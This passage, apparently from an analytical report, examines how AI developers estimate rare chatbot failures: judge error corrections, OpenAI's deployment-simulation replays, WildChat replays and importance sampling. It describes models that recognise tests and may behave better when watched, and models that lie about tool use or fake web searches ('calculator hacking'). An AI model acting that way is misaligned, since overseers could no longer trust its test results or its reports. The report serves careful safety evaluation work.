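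The same errors can make an improvement look smaller than it is. If the true rate fell by 90%, from 100 to 10 per 100,000, this judge's figure would fall by only 43%, from 190 to 109. That may be another reason OpenAI's production estimates show smaller gains than two of its hard sets. On a hard set where 10% of replies fail, the judge's figure would be 9.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. Its false alarm rate would probably be higher there, because hard conversations contain more borderline replies.

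Judge error can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. If the new model's style led the judge to mistakenly flag 0.05% of acceptable replies instead of 0.1%, the measured failure rate would fall from 109 to 59 per 100,000, even if the model failed just as often. This could happen with ChatGPT because OpenAI uses the same guides to train its models and to track their performance. A model could learn phrases that graders rate highly without becoming much better for the person reading them.

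### Correcting the judge

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Pinterest keeps in reserve, subtracts the judge's false alarm rate *f* from the measured rate and divides the result by *r* − *f*, where *r* is the share of violations that the judge catches. In the example, this gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 10 per 100,000. But because the measured rate and *f* are nearly equal, a small error in *f* changes the result greatly. If OpenAI estimated *f* at 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would be 21 per 100,000. An estimate of 0.11% would make the rate slightly negative, which is impossible.

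Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance when the error rates are themselves estimates. Let π be the true rate and *g* the measured rate in *n* replies, and let someone estimate *r* from *k*₁ known violations and *f* from *k*₀ known acceptable replies. Then

variance = [*g*(1 − *g*)/*n* + π²*r*(1 − *r*)/*k*₁ + (1 − π)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*k*₀] / (*r* − *f*)²

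When π is tiny, the term for *r* almost vanishes, while the term for *f* stays nearly the same size. Collecting more traffic reduces only the first term. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a prevalence anywhere from zero to about 10%.

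A large survey doesn't help if people treat uncertain error rates as known. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) uses a Spanish survey of 61,075 people, about 5% of whom tested positive for past Covid-19. The test's false alarm rate was estimated at zero, with a 95% interval up to 3.5%. With the detection rate held at 82.1%, the estimated prevalence is 6.1% if the false alarm rate is zero and 1.9% if it is 3.5%.

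*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language model judges, with intervals that include this uncertainty. For a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, about 200 human-labelled examples can bring the interval below ten percentage points. That is useful for a hard set where a tenth of replies fail, but far too wide for a rate of 10 per 100,000. Estimating a false alarm rate of 0.1% to within a hundredth of a percentage point takes about 380,000 acceptable replies with trusted labels. A random sample of that size would contain about 38 real violations, so the people labelling it could get a better estimate by counting them, without using the judge.

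Checking the flags takes much less work. If people read 1,000 randomly chosen flags from the judge in the example, they would find about 83 real violations. They could then estimate that the judge catches between 7 and 11 violations per 100,000, but they would still be uncertain how many it misses.

A judge can miss so many failures that the formula has nothing to correct. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated transaction agents, the judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present and flagged nothing in one batch. A near-zero flag rate still gives some information, although the study calls it uninformative. If a judge reliably catches one failure in five, no flags in *n* independent replies puts the true failure rate below about 15/*n*, by the rule of three. But it is hard to know whether the judge catches one in five of the failures in that particular batch.

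Comparing an old model with a new one adds another risk, because the judge may make different errors on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the difference *r* − *f* to measure how well judges separate right from wrong answers. On biology questions, one judge's difference was 0.53 for answers from one model and 0.18 for answers from another. There, a correction using the same error rates for both models confidently ranked the less accurate model higher. Correcting OpenAI's before-and-after figures would therefore require trusted labels for replies from both models.

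### Clinicians who disagree a quarter of the time

All these corrections assume that someone can label replies correctly. When OpenAI had several clinicians rate the same replies as desirable or undesirable, the clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people who each rated 80% of replies desirable at random would agree 68% of the time.

If every reply has a correct rating and the clinicians err independently and equally often, agreement of 71% to 77% means that each clinician is wrong 13% to 18% of the time. Such errors make improvements look smaller. If undesired replies really fell from 40% to 10%, a drop of 75%, clinicians who are wrong 15% of the time would report a fall from 43% to 22%, a drop of 49%. That is within the range of improvements that OpenAI's clinicians found. Their smaller figures could therefore mean that the real change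 was larger than they measured, or that graders rated the new model too generously.

The clinicians rated difficult replies and would surely agree more often about ordinary ones, such as recipes. But most replies that a production judge flags are also difficult, and people who disagree on a quarter of such cases can't determine whether the judge's false alarm rate is 0.09% or 0.11%.

### Why OpenAI keeps making the tests harder

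OpenAI deliberately makes its tests hard enough that models don't yet score near 100%. When every new model gets almost everything right, a test is saturated and can't show which model is better. If a test has 1,000 typical conversations and the failure rate halves from 0.1% to 0.05%, the expected number of failures drops from one to a half, and no one would notice. If the failure rate on 1,000 hard conversations halves from 20% to 10%, the number of failures drops from 200 to 100. This is a good argument for using hard tests to compare models.

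But hard tests become too easy as models improve, and developers who replace or revise them can't compare the new scores directly with earlier ones. In November 2025, OpenAI published new scores for the same two GPT-5 versions in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*.

| Hard test | August model, as published in October | August model, as published in November | October model, as published in October | October model, as published in November |
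|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 25.1% | 92.6% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 68.8% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 89.3% | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 94.3% |

The update cut failures on the self-harm intent test by 47% according to the October scores, but made no difference according to the November scores. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy in the November document, although it warned in October that the two new tests might evolve. The large gains in mental health and emotional reliance remained after the rescoring.

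OpenAI also compared results on the hard tests with early measurements on live users. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test but better with live users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. The test conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from past models in their earlier turns, so they measure whether a model can recover from earlier models' mistakes. A new model that rarely makes those mistakes could do better with real users even if it is worse at recovering from them. Most of the other live results had wide error bars because bad replies are rare and the trials were small.

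By May 2026 OpenAI had switched to testing with simulated users who react to what the model writes, partly because models were already scoring near the maximum on earlier tests. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model scored 99.9% on mental health, 96.3% on emotional reliance and 91.3% on self-harm. Two of the model's predecessors had already scored 100% on mental health, so that test also left little room for improvement.

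The denominator had also changed, because the older tests count only the final reply of each conversation and these count every reply. In conversations with 20 replies each, a score of 91.3% would mean that only 16% of conversations had no violations, if violations occurred independently. If the violations were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, more than 90% of conversations would have none.

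Ten days later, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI said that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had "improved by 50%" on tests that imitate high-risk situations. It did not give the scores before and after, or a production rate. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, which removes three quarters of the failures, or a rise from 20% to 30%, which removes an eighth.

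The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again uses simulated users to test mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three. It repeats that the error rates don't represent average traffic, and adds that readers should generally not compare them directly with scores in earlier cards. Readers can compare the models within one card, but they can't work out from those scores how often a suicidal user now gets a bad answer.

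## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A developer can measure how often a new model fails in production only after users have encountered the failures. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating that rate before release. The new model writes the next reply in real conversations that people had with an older model. People bring a new model much the same requests as the last one, so these conversations should resemble its deployment distribution far more closely than a set of hard cases does.

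OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the reasoning ("Thinking") models of the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The forecast for GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, shows how the method works:

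1. The researchers pick user messages at random from conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including GPT-5.2's reply.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply, in a set-up that imitates ChatGPT as closely as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. The researchers fix the judge's instructions for each kind of failure. The share of new replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
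5. After release, the same judge labels a random sample of GPT-5.4's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked only the last reply in each conversation for 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included lying about tools and "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The comparison for GPT-5.4 used about 700,000 real conversations from the second and third weeks after release.

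Step 5 allows the forecast to be checked against the rate measured in production, which is possible for few safety scores. But the same judge produces both numbers. If it wrongly flags the same share of acceptable replies in the replay and in production, the forecast will look more accurate than it is. For 14 of the 20 categories, the production rate was below 50 per 100,000 replies, so false alarms could make up much of it. A good match therefore shows only that the replay predicted how often the judge would flag replies in production, which may differ from the true failure rate.

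### Turning hard prompts into a rival forecast

OpenAI already had a hard test called Challenging Prompts, made of production prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of its harassment prompts, but in production the judge flagged only 63.4 replies per 100,000 for harassment. Its compliance rate was therefore 79% on Challenging Prompts and 99.94% in production. The hard test also ranked categories in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content, yet in production violations involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving graphic violence.

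Williams and colleagues turned these scores into forecasts in two ways. To predict direction, they checked whether the new model failed on more or fewer hard prompts than its predecessor. To predict a rate, they fitted a line for each category through the results of the three earlier models:

log *q* = α log *x* + β

Here *x* is the failure rate on the hard prompts and *q* the rate in production. Three points are very few for fitting two unknowns, and for sexual content the fit predicted that models failing more often on the hard prompts would fail less often in production. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had failed on 5.4%, 6.6% and 3.9% of the hard prompts, while their production rates were 69.4, 53.0 and 88.7 per 100,000. GPT-5.1 therefore had the highest failure rate on the test but the lowest in production, and the fitted α is about −0.96. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the hard prompts, so the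 line forecast a production rate of 54 per 100,000, well below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate rose to 110.

A test that has become too easy causes a different error. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent crime, which led to a forecast failure rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

The researchers also compared the replay with a forecast that needs no testing, namely that each failure will be exactly as common as it was with the previous model.

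### How often the replay was right

Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which a type of forbidden content covered by the hard prompts became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the hard prompts did in seven.

Extremism accounts for three of the five cases that separate the two methods. None of the models failed on any hard prompt about extremism, so the hard prompts predicted no change, which counts as wrong. Leaving extremism out, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, where the replay got all four right and the hard prompts two. The others are retrospective. (The team's forum post, also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, wrongly attributes the whole 92% to the GPT-5.4 study.)

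Selecting cases by how much the production rate changed also relies on information that developers don't have before release, when they can see only the predicted changes. In Williams and colleagues' table, the replay predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and was right about the direction in 10 of those (83%). The failure rate on hard prompts changed by at least that much in 17 cases and was right about the direction in 13 (76%). This gap is much smaller than the one between 92% and 54% when cases are selected by the change in production.

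The forecasts of actual rates were also mixed. The table gives some of them for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000. The hard prompts don't cover the last three categories.

| Category | Replay forecast | Hard-prompt forecast | GPT-5.2's rate ("no change") | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
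| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | – | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | – | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | – | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The replay forecast was more accurate than the hard-prompt forecast in six of nine categories. It was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, which is hardly better than chance. It was the only forecast that predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, but it also predicted large falls in fabricated facts and calculator hacking, both of which rose.

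OpenAI's public announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are less impressive than they sound. Some failures are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change, and both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

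### Three versions of the same test

Williams and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, along with a scoring rule. If the judge flags *K* of *N* real conversations and the forecast rate was *p*, the penalty is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

which is larger the more improbable the forecast made the actual count. An error of a given proportion costs more for a common failure than for a rare one. Fabricated facts, at 322 per 100,000, weigh about 70 times as much as extremism, at 4.6.

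To get a p-value, the researchers took the difference in penalty between two methods for each category and asked how often randomly flipping the signs of those differences would favour the replay at least as strongly. With nine categories there are 512 ways to set the signs. They ran the test on three versions of the forecasts:

| Version | Wins against no change | p | Wins against hard prompts | p |
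|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI made before GPT-5.4 came out, did not clearly beat either rival. The team then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts the day before looking at the production data. Afterwards they found a mistake that had weakened the hard-prompt forecasts, and another that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the replay look worse, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing them. They also say the final result against hard prompts should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections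 after seeing the outcomes.

No version supported the hypothesis that the replay would beat the no-change forecast. In the final version, the result depends on a single category, because the average would favour the replay if fabricated facts were excluded. Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But it did better in only three of the other nine, and a split like this is almost bound to occur because a no-change forecast is most accurate where little changes.

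### Where the 21-fold error came from

Replaying conversations gave a forecast of 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The gap could have arisen because people asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the model behaved differently in the replay environment than in ChatGPT.

To separate these, the researchers later ran a third measurement, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own production conversations. The model and the mix of conversations are then the same as in production, so any gap beyond chance must come from the environment. The total error is the product of two ratios:

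forecast / real rate = (forecast / self-replay rate) × (self-replay rate / real rate)

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the shift in conversations, and the second measures that of the environment. These effects can cancel out, so the forecast can be right by luck, for example if the shift halves it and the environment doubles it.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own, which they say they have since fixed. That is encouraging because engineers can repair a replay, even though they can't control what users will ask.

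Comparing one replay with another also cancels out any error that affects old and new models equally. OpenAI used this method for the forecasts in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It replayed conversations from GPT-5.5's use with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then reported the difference. It predicted, for example, that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not correct for the number of categories, so in 20 such tests, about two changes would count as significant by chance.

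In the same document, OpenAI reports that the median error of a self-replay by GPT-5.5 was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for the other categories, where several gaps were too large to be noise. OpenAI also says it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the replay software had changed too much. A developer that keeps improving its method has to keep the old version running until its forecasts can be checked.

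### Rates that drift from week to week

The mix of conversations mattered less than the environment in the GPT-5.4 study, but failure rates can change even when the model doesn't. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each deployment and found that the median category's rate varied more from week to week than it changed from one model to the next. For the categories that changed most, the new model made the larger difference. Part of the weekly variation comes from OpenAI updating the hidden instructions that ChatGPT gives its models.

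A compliance rate from one week of traffic depends partly on the week, because school holidays, news events and new features all change what people ask. For GPT-5.4, the researchers drew conversations from a long period, hoping to average out these changes, but they now think the most recent weeks would have been a better guide.

Recent conversations still can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. The old model also wrote the earlier replies in each replayed conversation, so the new model has to continue an exchange that the old one shaped. Replaying several turns instead of one might help, but the team found no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

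### When a model can tell that it's a test

Replayed conversations also look real because they come from real use. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from ordinary use or from a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for homework help.

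Recognition matters if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Let *a* be the share of items it recognises as tests, *f*₁ its failure rate on those and *f*₀ its failure rate on the rest. The measured failure rate is

*a* *f*₁ + (1 − *a*) *f*₀

Suppose a model breaks a rule 10% of the time when it classifies a situation as real and 1% of the time when it classifies it as a test. If it correctly classifies 99% of the test items, its compliance rate on the test will be about 98.9%. If it misclassifies only 5% of otherwise comparable real situations as tests, its compliance rate there will be about 90.5%. A larger test would estimate the 98.9% more precisely but would not reveal the gap.

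The bias can also go the other way. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly treats a real environment as a toy one where nothing matters.

The size of the effect in practice is less certain. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 27% of runs on one set of tests designed to tempt models into scheming, but in only 1.2% of runs on another set designed to tempt them into cheating. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

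The replay probably didn't forecast failure rates better than the hard prompts because of models recognizing when they are being tested. The hard prompts also come from real conversations, and OpenAI says that tests drawn from production traffic don't have this problem. The hard prompts were not among the tests that GPT-5.2 had to classify.

Replays of coding work look less natural than replays of chat. A coding agent may use hundreds of tools in one task, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be dangerous, so a second model simulates the tools' responses. In a replay of about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a judge compared real and simulated runs side by side. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the second model the original conversation, the code as it was at the time,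 and examples of past tool responses. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the runs apart. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the rate was between 42% and 43%.

In its September 2026 replay of 54,218 such tasks, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra also drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. To check whether Astra behaved better only because it suspected a test, OpenAI kept only the tasks on which neither model had shown such awareness, and the reduction was about the same, at 57%. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, which tested Astra separately on invented scenarios, found awareness in 41% to 51% of runs and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour there were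 not substantial evidence either way.

A low rate of test awareness in a replay doesn't always mean the replay is realistic. According to a reply under the team's forum post, unexpected tool failures are one reason models suspect a test. The reply's writer thinks this is why awareness was lower in the chat replays than in real use.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay conversations from WildChat. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the resulting failure rates with those in production. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent production data. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with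 50% for guessing.

These are useful results for conversations that were two to three years old. An error factor of 2.44 is small enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but too large to show whether a new model is 30% safer than the last.

The companion post by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, reports larger errors than the paper. In the categories other than forbidden content, forecasts were off by an average factor of 3.6 when the judge could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when it could not, compared with 2.5 and 3.1 in the paper. The post covers five models instead of three, adding OpenAI's o3 and the original GPT-5, and uses a slightly different list of categories. In both studies, forecasts were less accurate without the reasoning, which outsiders normally can't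 see, although in the paper the difference could be chance. The loss of accuracy varied by category, and for concealed uncertainty, where the judge needs to see doubts that appear only in the reasoning, the error grew about threefold.

WildChat did worst on the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They report errors about 37 times larger there than elsewhere. The 37-fold figure can't be an ordinary average of the same errors as the 3.6, because these six categories are among the eight behind the 3.6. A few very large errors probably dominate it. The weakness is easy to believe, since about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting.

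Public data allow comparisons between companies, which private data can't. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios. Ranking those models by their WildChat results gave almost the same order as ranking them by Petri score (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether this is because everyday chats reveal something general about a model's safety or because Petri's overall score depends mostly on everyday faults, such as making things up, rather than on the dangerous behaviour it was built to find.

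### What the sample leaves out

The production rates cover only part of ChatGPT's use. OpenAI excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, API traffic, and users who had opted out of having their data used to improve its models. Someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, so the excluded conversations could contain more misuse than the ones OpenAI sampled.

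All of this evidence comes from one developer, which supplied the models, the conversations, the judge and most of the researchers. Anyone can replay WildChat, but only OpenAI can check the forecasts against ChatGPT's traffic. Press coverage doesn't test them independently. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, for example, only repeats the 92% and 54% figures. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because it consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT.

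Replaying conversations can also miss rare failures. By the rule of three, a failure must occur in at least about 0.003% of conversations for a sample of 100,000 to have a 95% chance of containing at least one example. At that rate, the sample would contain about three examples on average, too few to estimate the rate well.

Williams and colleagues give almost the same figure, 0.00286%, for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour in 700,000 conversations, but under stricter conditions. They require ten examples instead of one, allow for up to ten new kinds, and assume that their audit detects every kind that appears ten times. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic, but there is little evidence that it would detect a new kind if one were present. Its one known success is calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which it detected in retrospect and which was the most common misbehaviour in the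 study. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

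## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a random sample

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will still produce failures that are too rare to show up in a replay. If each use fails with probability *p*, then *n* uses lead to *np* failures on average. If the uses are also independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of happening on each use, a million uses will produce one failure on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

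The expected number of failures and the chance of any failure are easy to confuse because they nearly agree when *np* is small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) confuses them in a footnote, which gives the chance of any failure in the same example as approximately 1 instead of 63%. The 63% also assumes that uses are independent, while the expected number is the same either way. If failures came in bursts of ten, perhaps because a user who gets one bad answer asks for more, a million uses would still contain one failure on average, but the chance of any would be about 10%.

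### Rare requests and rare answers

A language model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same request can get different answers. A failure can therefore be rare because few requests cause it, or because each request causes it only occasionally. Suppose two chatbots both fail once in a million uses. One fails every time on one request in a million and never on the rest, while the other fails on every request with a probability of one in a million. Testers can't tell them apart from a random sample of uses. But someone who finds a request that makes the first chatbot fail can reuse it and share it, whereas someone attacking the second needs about a million attempts for each failure.

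An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), tested estimation methods on three very small models. The models answered deterministically, so all the randomness came from the inputs, which were random strings such as Python code fragments or English words. A "failure" occurred when the model's next word fragment was a particular one. Because the models were so small, Wu and Hilton could run each on about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

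The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output, then corrected for the bias the search introduced. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity were less accurate but still beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because a search can fail to find any such input. If a model computed a cryptographic hash (a scrambled fingerprint of its input), nobody could find an input that leads to a given output, even though the probability of that output is easy to work out.

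Searches already fail this way on more ordinary problems. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest outputs, searches often find no triggering input and so return an estimate of zero. They also object that Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

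Angell and colleagues studied rare answers to a fixed request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, in plain wording with no jailbreak. Each model answered every request once by choosing the most probable word at each step, then 10,000 times by sampling its words at random. An automatic judge scored all the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
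|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of random answers sampled per request can also reverse the ranking of two models. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 samples it gave harmful answers to more.

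A made-up example shows how this can happen. Model A fails half the time on 5% of requests, and Model B fails one time in 1,000 on 70% of requests. Neither model fails on the rest. In a single try, A fails on 2.5% of requests and B on 0.07%. After 10,000 tries at each request, A has failed at least once on 5% of requests and B on 70%. B is much safer for people who ask once, and A is safer against an attacker who can automate thousands of attempts and recognise a useful answer. The right-hand column of the table is relevant to that attacker, but it doesn't show how many harmful answers ordinary users get.

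Counting requests that get at least one harmful answer in 10,000 also requires a very accurate judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, it would report a harmful answer to 63% of requests from a model that never gave any. For Olmo, 17.9% of requests had at least one flagged answer, so if the judge's false alarm rate was the same for every request, it can't have been much above 1 in 50,000 on Olmo's answers. At that rate, false alarms could explain at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B.

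The judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied several judging procedures to the same 100 answers to each of 50 requests, and the success rates differed sharply. One cause of error was incoherent text that repeated words from the request, which some procedures may count as help.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

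Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests produces more than three million answers per model, but a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would still appear only once per request on average. Angell and colleagues reduce the work with importance sampling. They alter the model so that it refuses less often, draw answers from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. Pinterest applies the same principle when it samples risky posts more often and then gives each less weight.

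For a given request, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives the answer *x*, and let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the altered model does. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The original model's failure probability *P* is the total probability of its harmful answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the total unchanged:

*P* = sum of *p*(*x*) × *h*(*x*) = sum of *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

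The last expression is an average over the altered model's answers, so a tester can estimate it by drawing *k* answers from that model:

estimate of *P* = (1/*k*) × sum of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

If the altered model gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The tester can calculate each model's probability of giving that answer by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model could produce every harmful answer that the original could. Angell and colleagues can guarantee this by blending some of the original model into the altered one.

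Suppose that a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 10% in the altered one, and that each harmful answer has the same weight. That weight must be 0.001, since 10% × 0.001 is 1 in 10,000. A tester who draws 500 answers expects 50 harmful ones and an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. If *s* is the share of answers that are harmful, the relative standard error is

√((1 − *s*) / (*s* × *k*)) = √(0.9 / 50) ≈ 13%

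With plain sampling, *s* is 0.0001, and reaching the same 13% takes about 556,000 answers. Importance sampling would cut that number by a factor of more than 1,100.

### Why the reported saving is so much smaller

Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers when they sample from an altered model. That range partly reflects how they measured it. They compared estimates from 500 or 1,000 altered-model answers with estimates from 10,000 unaltered-model answers, so the comparison could not have shown a reduction greater than 20-fold.

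Ten thousand plain answers are also a poor standard for checking estimates of the rarest failures. When a request's failure probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size contains no failures 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues left requests with no observed failures out of their main comparison, so the remaining plain estimates at this probability are on average 1.6 times too high. They acknowledge that plain estimates are noisy in this range. A test of this size can't closely confirm the abstract's claim that 500 samples suffice for probabilities around 1 in 10,000, though the claim may be correct.

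Real harmful answers also have unequal weights, unlike those in the idealised example. Suppose the altered model still gives harmful answers 10% of the time, but only one answer in 10,000 is harmful in a certain style that accounts for a tenth of the original model's failures. Each harmful answer in that style then has a weight of 0.1, while the others have weights of about 0.0009. The relative error with 500 answers rises from 13% to 46%. Plain sampling would need about 47,000 answers to match that, so the saving drops from a factor of 1,100 to 93.

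The error also becomes harder to notice, because about 95% of the time the 500 answers include none in the neglected style. The estimate is then typically 10% too low. When one does appear, the estimate roughly triples. If the altered model neglected most of the original's failures rather than a tenth of them, the usual estimate would be far too low.

Liu and colleagues, who propose a rival method, tested importance sampling on Llama-3.1-8B in five runs of 1,024 answers each. The third column below gives the "effective" number of harmful answers, which is how many equally weighted ones would carry as much information. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the typical error plain sampling would have with the same number of answers.

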